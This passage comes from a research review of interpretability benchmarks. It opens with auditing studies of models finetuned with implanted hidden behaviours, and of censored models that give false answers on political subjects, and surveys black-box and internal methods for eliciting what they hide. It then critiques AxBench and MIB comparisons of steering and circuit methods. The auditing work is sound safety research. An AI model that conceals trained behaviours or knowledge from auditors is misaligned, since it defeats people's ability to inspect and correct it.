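Minder and colleagues think these traces are a form of overfitting. All the finetuning examples share a subject, so the model can improve its predictions by representing that subject constantly, even in unrelated text. They found little or no such trace after ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. When they mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the finetuning data, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the score for identifying roughly the right subject.

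Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem. For an earlier draft of their paper, they trained the secret word and gender models on no unrelated data, which made internal tools look unrealistically good at finding the secret word. They then retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated data as data about the secret.

Implanted behaviours can make black-box tools look too good as well. Automated text completion succeeded in about 85% of runs on AuditBench models that learned from documents. Its overall average of 58% implies a rate of only about 31% on models that learned from conversations. Text completion has the model write documents, so it plausibly works best on models trained on documents. A behaviour that emerged from ordinary training wouldn't have a set of documents describing it.

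Finetuning can also change a model in unintended ways, and an investigator could notice these changes without learning anything about the intended behaviour. In an earlier version of AuditBench, a data error made many of the models with the stronger training invent replies from the user. An automated check found this in 20.3% of the investigation transcripts it sampled. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. In the gender experiment by Kempf and colleagues, both methods reported side effects of the finetuning, such as shorter and less detailed answers, instead of the hidden assumption.

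In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) study models from Chinese developers rather than models with implanted behaviours. These models often give false answers about politically sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer correctly. The test has 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts, which the researchers took from another model's answers and checked with a third model.

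The models answered most truthfully when they continued plain text outside the chat format, were shown examples of truthful answers, or were finetuned on honest answers about other subjects. Steering with a difference-in-means direction for truthfulness was less effective. Asking the censored model to assess its own answers detected false ones nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated statements were about as accurate and used less compute.

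This is good evidence that black-box methods can also do well on behaviour that researchers didn't implant. But the ranking of methods depends on the questions. Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the models sometimes answer truthfully over ones that the models always refuse. They expect that the best method for the second kind would be to remove the refusal direction from the model's weights, which is an intervention on internals.

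The researchers also knew which subjects the models censor, so the test measures how well a method elicits the truth about a known subject, not whether an investigator could discover the censorship. Implanted behaviours are still the most practical way to test discovery because the researchers know the right answer. However, success rates on these tests are poor estimates of how often a tool would find a problem in a newly released model, and results that hold for only one way of implanting the behaviour deserve little weight.

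## Why fair comparison is difficult across models, data and tasks

A benchmark can give every method the same test and still favour some of them, because the methods start with different information and receive different amounts of tuning. The ranking also depends on which models, layers and concepts the test uses.

### What each method receives

The table compares five methods as AxBench and MIB ran them.

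| Method | What specifies the concept or variable | Examples | Tuning | Work for one more concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering prompt (AxBench) | A description | None | None | One request to GPT-4o-mini |
| DiffMean (AxBench) | Texts with and without the concept | 144 | 14 steering factors per concept | One run of the model on each text |
| LoRA (AxBench) | Answers that contain the concept | 72 | Up to 40 combinations of settings, chosen once | 24 rounds of training on the answers |
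| Pretrained SAE (AxBench) | A feature's label | None, or 144 for SAE-A | 14 steering factors per concept | A search through the labels |
| DAS (MIB) | An algorithm's output for every swap | About 300 to 30,000 | Number of directions, set by hand | One training run per layer and token position |

The SAE row doesn't include the large one-time effort of training the SAE and labeling its features, which has to happen before anyone can search the labels.

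In AxBench, the difference in supervision between prompting and the trained methods is smaller than it looks. GPT-4o-mini turns the same description into either a steering prompt or a set of training answers, so the answers contain no human knowledge that the prompt lacks. The difference would be larger for a concept that people can recognise but not easily describe, such as one author's style. DiffMean and LoRA could learn from samples of the author's writing, while a prompt would need a good description or samples of its own.

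DAS needs the most specific supervision. It requires a full algorithm for the task, and its training objective is close to the accuracy that MIB measures.

### Equal labels, equal total cost or equal cost per concept

The comparison is fairer if every method gets only a description of the concept. Of the five methods, only prompting and the plain SAE meet this condition. Wu and colleagues also tested a third option, a network that reads a description and produces a ReFT-r1 direction for it. They trained the network on almost 16,000 concepts, leaving out the 500 test concepts. At layer 20 of the 2B and 9B models, the generated directions scored 0.415 and 0.466 in steering, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting and 0.151 and 0.191 for the SAE. So the SAE comes last even when no method gets examples of the test concept, although the network did learn from examples of many other concepts.

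If every method gets the same 144 examples instead, SAE-A is the right SAE to compare with DiffMean, and it averages 0.157 to DiffMean's 0.239. Prompting should then get the examples too, which AxBench doesn't try. The exact number of examples may not matter much, since performance levelled off when Wu and colleagues increased it from 6 to 144 for ReFT-r1 on ten concepts.

Total cost gives a different comparison. If an SAE costs F dollars to train and label, and each concept is then s dollars cheaper than with a supervised method, the SAE pays off after F/s concepts. The training data for one AxBench concept cost about $0.008. If an SAE cost $5,000 (an invented figure) and saved this amount per concept, it would pay off after 625,000 concepts, far more than the roughly 16,000 or 131,000 features in the AxBench dictionaries for which the paper gives a size. The data for 16,000 concepts would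 cost about $128. This calculation ignores the cost of running the models, but it shows why a supervised dictionary can be cheaper when the concepts are known. Part of the SAE's training cost also goes to features that nobody asked for, which are useful only if the user wants to discover something.

Someone who downloads a published SAE doesn't pay for its training, so the cost per additional concept is more relevant. Finding a feature only takes a search, which gives the SAE an apparent advantage, but steering with that feature also requires choosing a steering factor. In AxBench, this means generating answers to five instructions at each of 14 factors, 70 answers in total, and rating each answer three times. The 210 ratings would cost about 2.5 cents at the GPT-4o-mini prices that Wu and colleagues list, assuming 400 input tokens and 100 output tokens per rating. That is about three times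 the cost of the training data. DiffMean also has this cost, while prompting and LoRA don't.

Choosing a factor is therefore a large part of the work of steering with an added direction. Bao and colleagues avoid most of the work of choosing the factor by training it together with the direction.

### Tuning can move a method from last place

The clearest example of the effect of tuning is AxBench's supervised steering vector, a direction trained to make answers with the concept more likely. It came last in steering, with an average of 0.026, below even the linear probe. During training, the vector was always added at a strength of 1. When Wu, Yu and colleagues later varied the strength during training and searched widely for good settings, the same kind of vector did much better. Bao and colleagues put the results side by side:

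| How training handles the steering factor | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 0.072 | 0.024 |
| Varied at random | 0.663 | 0.788 |
| Trained together with the direction | 0.736 | 0.821 |

All three rows use the same training objective and add one vector at one layer. With a better training procedure, a vector trained on example answers scores higher than ReFT-r1, which gets 0.633 and 0.630 at these sites. A reader of AxBench could have concluded that training a vector this way doesn't work.

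AxBench's tuning was uneven. The listed settings allow 192 combinations for ReFT-r1 on the 2B model and 40 for LoRA. Wu and colleagues chose ReFT-r1's settings based on concept detection rather than steering, so its steering score may be too low. They tuned on ten of the 500 test concepts, which is too few to change the averages much.

Wu, Yu and colleagues tuned more evenly. They gave each pair of method and training objective 72 tuning runs on the Gemma-2 models and 168 on the larger Gemma-3 models. LoRA with its original objective then scored 0.710 and 0.723 on the two 2B concept lists, compared with 0.637 and 0.641 in AxBench. On the 9B model, it scored slightly lower than in AxBench. They also varied LoRA's strength during training, so the tuning budget isn't the only difference. Still, LoRA's scores shifted by up to 0.08 between two studies by largely the same researchers.

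Giving every method the same number of tuning runs isn't perfectly fair either, because a method with two settings to tune needs fewer runs than one with six. Wu, Yu and colleagues write that a more exhaustive search might improve LoRA and LoReFT. Plotting each method's best score against the number of runs would show whether the score was still improving when the search ended.

The form of the intervention can also matter. When Wu and colleagues clamped SAE features instead of adding their directions, the average fell from 0.165 to 0.088. This is surprising because the two should be nearly equivalent for a feature that is inactive on most tokens. The gap may arise because their printed formula subtracts the feature's value before the activation function sets small values to zero, so inactive features also contribute. Jørgensen and Hansen got much better results with clamping, but they also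 selected their features differently.

### What published SAEs and tokenisers leave out

Researchers can only include an SAE in a comparison if someone has trained one for the model, and a test like AxBench also needs automatic labels. This is why so much of the evidence comes from Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. When Wu and colleagues built AxBench, SAEs for Gemma-2-27B existed but had no public labels, so the 9B model was the largest they could use. Wang and colleagues avoided this limit by training new SAEs for Qwen-2.5-3B, but this requires much more compute.

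Even for Gemma-2-2B, the available SAEs were trained on the base model, while AxBench steers the instruction-tuned model. If instruction tuning changes how the model represents concepts, the SAE features could be slightly wrong for the tuned model.

The scores show no sign of such a penalty. The plain SAE averages 0.164 in steering on the 2B model and 0.166 on the 9B model, where at least the layer-20 SAE was trained on the instruction-tuned version. In detection it does better on the 2B model, with AUROCs of 0.735 and 0.755 against 0.631 and 0.659 on the 9B model. The models and dictionaries differ in other ways, so the mismatch could still do some harm, but these scores make it an unlikely explanation for the SAE's low rank.

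Tokenisation limits MIB in a similar way. Gemma and Qwen write each digit separately, so answers such as 42 and 47 both start with the token "4", and the logit difference at that point is zero. Mueller and colleagues therefore left both models out of the arithmetic circuits. GPT-2 can't do the task (0% accuracy in addition and 10% in subtraction), so only Llama is left.

A score based on the whole answer would allow more models, but Qwen gets only 37% of the additions and 29% of the subtractions right, and a circuit for a task the model mostly fails would be hard to interpret. The IOI data also depend on tokenisation, because Mueller and colleagues used only names that are a single token in every model they tested. Anyone who adds a model with a different tokeniser has to check the names again and may have to remove some.

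### Missing results for the larger models

The MIB methods that need the most compute, exact edge patching and UGS, have results for only three of the 11 pairs of model and task. The missing pairs, which include all those with Gemma or Llama, are where results from these methods would be most informative. Because of these gaps, the two methods' averages can't be compared with those of methods that ran on all 11 pairs.

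The following averages come from the CMD scores that Mueller and colleagues report for each pair, with 0 as the best value.

| Method | GPT-2 and Qwen (3 pairs) | Gemma (3 pairs) | Llama (5 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.030 | 0.047 | 0.162 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.043 | 0.047 | 0.096 |
| EAP | 0.083 | 0.060 | 0.080 |
| UGS | 0.087 | – | – |
| Edge activation patching | 0.290 | – | – |

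On the two small models, GPT-2 and Qwen, EAP-IG-activations is the best of the three gradient methods and plain EAP is the worst. On Llama the order is reversed, so a researcher who tested only on the small models would have recommended the method that does worst of the three on Llama. Most of the reversal comes from the ARC science questions, on which EAP-IG-activations gets 0.30 and 0.37. The task may therefore matter more than the size of the model, but the design can't separate the two because GPT-2 and Qwen have no ARC results.

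### Results on larger and newer models

Wu, Yu and colleagues extended AxBench's steering test to Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B. In the table, all methods except prompting use their RePS training.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| One vector | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA | 0.798 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
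| LoReFT | 0.758 | 0.757 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

LoRA beats the single vector on the smallest model, but the vector beats LoRA on the three larger ones. LoReFT does about as well as the vector on the smallest model and far worse on the largest. From the 9B model upwards, prompting scores highest, and the vector reaches 82% to 83% of prompting's score.

The higher scores on Gemma-3 alone don't show that larger models are easier to steer. Wu, Yu and colleagues allowed answers of 768 tokens instead of 128, which leaves more room to mention a concept and still respond to the request. They also used only 100 concepts, taken from the SAE labels for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Comparing methods within a column of their table is therefore safer than comparing columns. The table has no SAE or DiffMean scores for Gemma-3, so we can't tell from it whether SAEs would still rank near the bottom.

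On Qwen2.5-32B, whether the prompt-only vectors of Bao and colleagues beat prompting depends on how the vectors are trained. They beat it when trained with a preference objective, but with the ordinary objective they score 1.049 against prompting's 1.060. The models tested all date from 2024 or early 2025 and are far smaller than current frontier models, so the results don't show how the methods would rank on frontier models.

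### How the choice of layer changes the order

The average over AxBench's four sites hides how much some methods depend on the layer. LoRA averages 0.615 and ReFT-r1 0.543, but the separate scores look different:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |

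On the 9B model, ReFT-r1 scores 0.028 higher than LoRA at layer 20 but 0.179 lower at layer 31. Its win rate against the SAE is also higher than LoRA's at layer 20 (83.6% vs. 79.9%) and lower at layer 31 (76.0% vs. 81.5%).

The column headings are misleading for LoRA, because Wu and colleagues apply it to the same four layers of a model in every column (layers 12, 20, 31 and 39 on the 9B model). Each site has its own 500 SAE labels, so moving from one column to the next changes only the list of concepts for LoRA, but both the list and the layer for ReFT-r1. LoRA's score falls by only 0.022 between the two columns while ReFT-r1's falls by 0.229, so the layer probably accounts for most of ReFT-r1's drop.

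The overall ranking of ReFT-r1 and LoRA on AxBench depends on which layers the benchmark includes. ReFT-r1 scores slightly higher on the earlier layer of each model, averaging 0.632 to LoRA's 0.620. On the later layers it averages 0.455 to LoRA's 0.611, which puts LoRA ahead overall.

Detection has a similar problem. ReFT-r1 has the highest AUROC at three of the four sites, but it ranks third in the overall average because it drops to 0.869 at layer 31 of the 9B model, where prompting is highest with 0.943.

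Averaging over fixed layers measures how well a method does at layers that weren't selected for it. A user would normally try several layers and keep the best, so a practical benchmark should select each method's layer using separate concepts and then report the score on the test concepts. LoRA's use of four layers also gives it an advantage unrelated to finetuning. Heyman and Vandeputte found that adding vectors at every layer instead of one greatly improved steering.

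### What the concept list and the prompts favour

AxBench uses SAE labels as its concepts, so the whole benchmark depends on the quality of those labels. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini wrote most of them, and Wu and colleagues note that the labels tend to describe particular tokens instead of more abstract ideas. Typical examples are "Layout attributes in a UI design context" and "References to academic papers and their formatting", which a user would rarely want a chatbot to express.

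Between 21% and 28% of the concepts at each site concern code, and another 7% to 9% concern mathematics, but the steering test uses general chatbot requests. A method may therefore have to work C++ syntax into travel advice. In the detection test, positive examples of a code concept are responses to code instructions, so the same concept can be reasonable for detection but strange for steering.

The training answers also create a difficulty for the trained methods. GPT-4o-mini is asked for answers that relate to the concept even if their overall meaning isn't fully coherent. LoRA and ReFT-r1 learn to imitate these answers, but the judge also rates relevance and fluency. Bao and colleagues point out that the training data represent only the concept and not the trade-off that AxBench scores. Better answers might raise the trained methods' scores without any change to the methods. AxBench's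 steering prompt similarly tells Gemma to include the concept even out of context, but Gemma can still decide how to fit it in.

The length of the user's request can also change the ranking. Requests in AxBench's ten-concept development sets average 13 to 21 tokens. Bao and colleagues also tested steering with 50 concepts on arithmetic problems, using prompts of about 1,000 tokens. On Qwen2.5-32B, their prompt-only vector had narrowly beaten the steering prompt on AxBench, but with the long prompts it scored 1.08 against 1.47. On Gemma-2-9B, the prompt-only vector had beaten a vector applied to every token on AxBench, 0.905 to 0.886. It lost with the long prompts, 0.58 to 0.75, probably because changes to only four tokens have less influence in a longer text.

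The choice of counterfactual similarly affects scores in MIB. Suppose an attention head only signals that the giver's name has appeared before. It is active in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". If the counterfactual replaces the giver with Bob, the head becomes inactive, so patching it can have an effect. If the counterfactual makes Mary the giver, a name is still repeated, so the head's output stays the same and every patching method gives it a score of zero. Both results are correct, but they measure the effects of different changes to the prompt, so scores for different types of counterfactual can't be compared.

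### How much of a difference is noise

Prompting doesn't act at a layer, so its scores in the two columns for the 2B model should differ only because of the choice of concepts and randomness in the answers and ratings. They differ by 0.033 (0.698 and 0.731). On the 9B model, the difference is 0.003. LoRA and LoReFT are applied at the same layers in both columns, and their scores differ by 0.004 to 0.022.

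The typical size of these six differences (the root mean square) is 0.019. Each column averages 500 concepts, so this gives a rough estimate of the standard deviation between concepts:

0.019 × √(500/2) ≈ 0.3

Full finetuning provides a check, because Wu and colleagues ran it on only 20 concepts per column. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the typical difference between columns by chance would be 0.3 × √(2/20), or about 0.095. The actual scores were 0.637 and 0.714, a difference of 0.077.

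Two methods tested on the same concepts can be compared more precisely, because a difficult concept tends to lower both scores. The standard error of the difference between their averages is

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂) / √n

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, r is the correlation between the methods' scores and n is the number of concepts. With s₁ = s₂ = 0.3 and an assumed r of 0.5, a 95% interval is about ±0.026 for 500 concepts and ±0.059 for 100.

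By this estimate, ReFT-r1's lead of 0.028 over LoRA at layer 20 is borderline, so the evidence that it wins there is weak. LoRA's lead of 0.179 at layer 31 is far too large to be noise, so the layer clearly matters. The prompt-only vector's lead of 0.042 on Qwen2.5-32B, measured on 100 concepts, is within the interval. These intervals also leave out biases that affect every concept, such as a judge that systematically favours one kind of answer.

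For detection, Wu and colleagues used a paired t-test and found no significant differences among DiffMean, the linear probe and ReFT-r1.

### How stable circuits and their rankings are

The main CMD table in MIB has no confidence intervals. Mueller and colleagues average the random circuits over three seeds but give only one number for each of the other methods. The scores for individual model-task pairs still allow a rough test of the ranking. EAP-IG-inputs has a lower CMD than EAP (lower is better) on four of the 11 pairs, a higher one on three and the same on four. Its average lead is 0.007, with a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.04 if the pairs are treated as a random sample. The pairs share models and tasks, so they aren't a random sample, but the result gives little reason to prefer EAP-IG-inputs on this metric.

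Such a test doesn't show whether the circuits are stable, because a method could find quite different circuits in two samples of data and get the same score both times. Nikankin and colleagues saw edges change sign between samples, which suggests that circuits may also change. But some of those edges may be too weak to enter a small circuit, so the sign changes don't directly show how much the circuit changes.

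A more direct measure is the overlap between circuits from different samples, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 80, they contain 120 different edges in total, so the overlap is 80/120, or 0.67. If both have a faithfulness of 0.95, the method consistently finds circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour, but a researcher should be careful about explaining the role of an edge that appears in only one of them.

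A leaderboard should report two uncertainty intervals for each score. The first shows how much the score varies with the test examples. If the leaderboard stores each example's logit differences, it can calculate this interval by resampling the examples without rerunning the model. The second shows how much the score varies with the data used to find the circuit, which requires rerunning the method on new samples. MIB's leaderboard receives finished scores or circuits instead of code, so it could calculate the second interval only if researchers submitted results from several samples.

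The same applies to the causal variable track, where reporting the best layer adds another source of error. Suppose a method has a true accuracy of 50% at all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. With 50 independent test questions, the standard error at each layer is about 7 percentage points. If errors were also independent across layers, the best layer would score about 64% on average. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller. Choosing the layer on separate questions would remove it.

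SAE training adds another source of variation. Barez and colleagues list feature instability across random seeds among the known failure modes of SAEs. A confidence interval calculated from a single published SAE reflects only variation in the test data, so it can't show whether another SAE trained the same way would have done better.

### Conditions for a fair test

- State what each method receives, and compare methods both with a description alone and with the same labelled examples.
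- Report one-off costs, the cost per additional concept and the cost of choosing a steering factor separately.
- Give every method the same tuning budget, tune it for the task being scored, and show whether more runs would still improve it.
- Choose the layer and steering factor on separate data, and rerun the baselines with the same judge, prompts and answer length.
- Include at least one concept list that doesn't come from SAE labels, long as well as short requests, and more than one kind of counterfactual.
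- Compare averages only over models and tasks on which all the methods ran, and publish the score for each pair.
- Report intervals for the differences between methods, and include repeated training or circuit discovery as well as new test examples.
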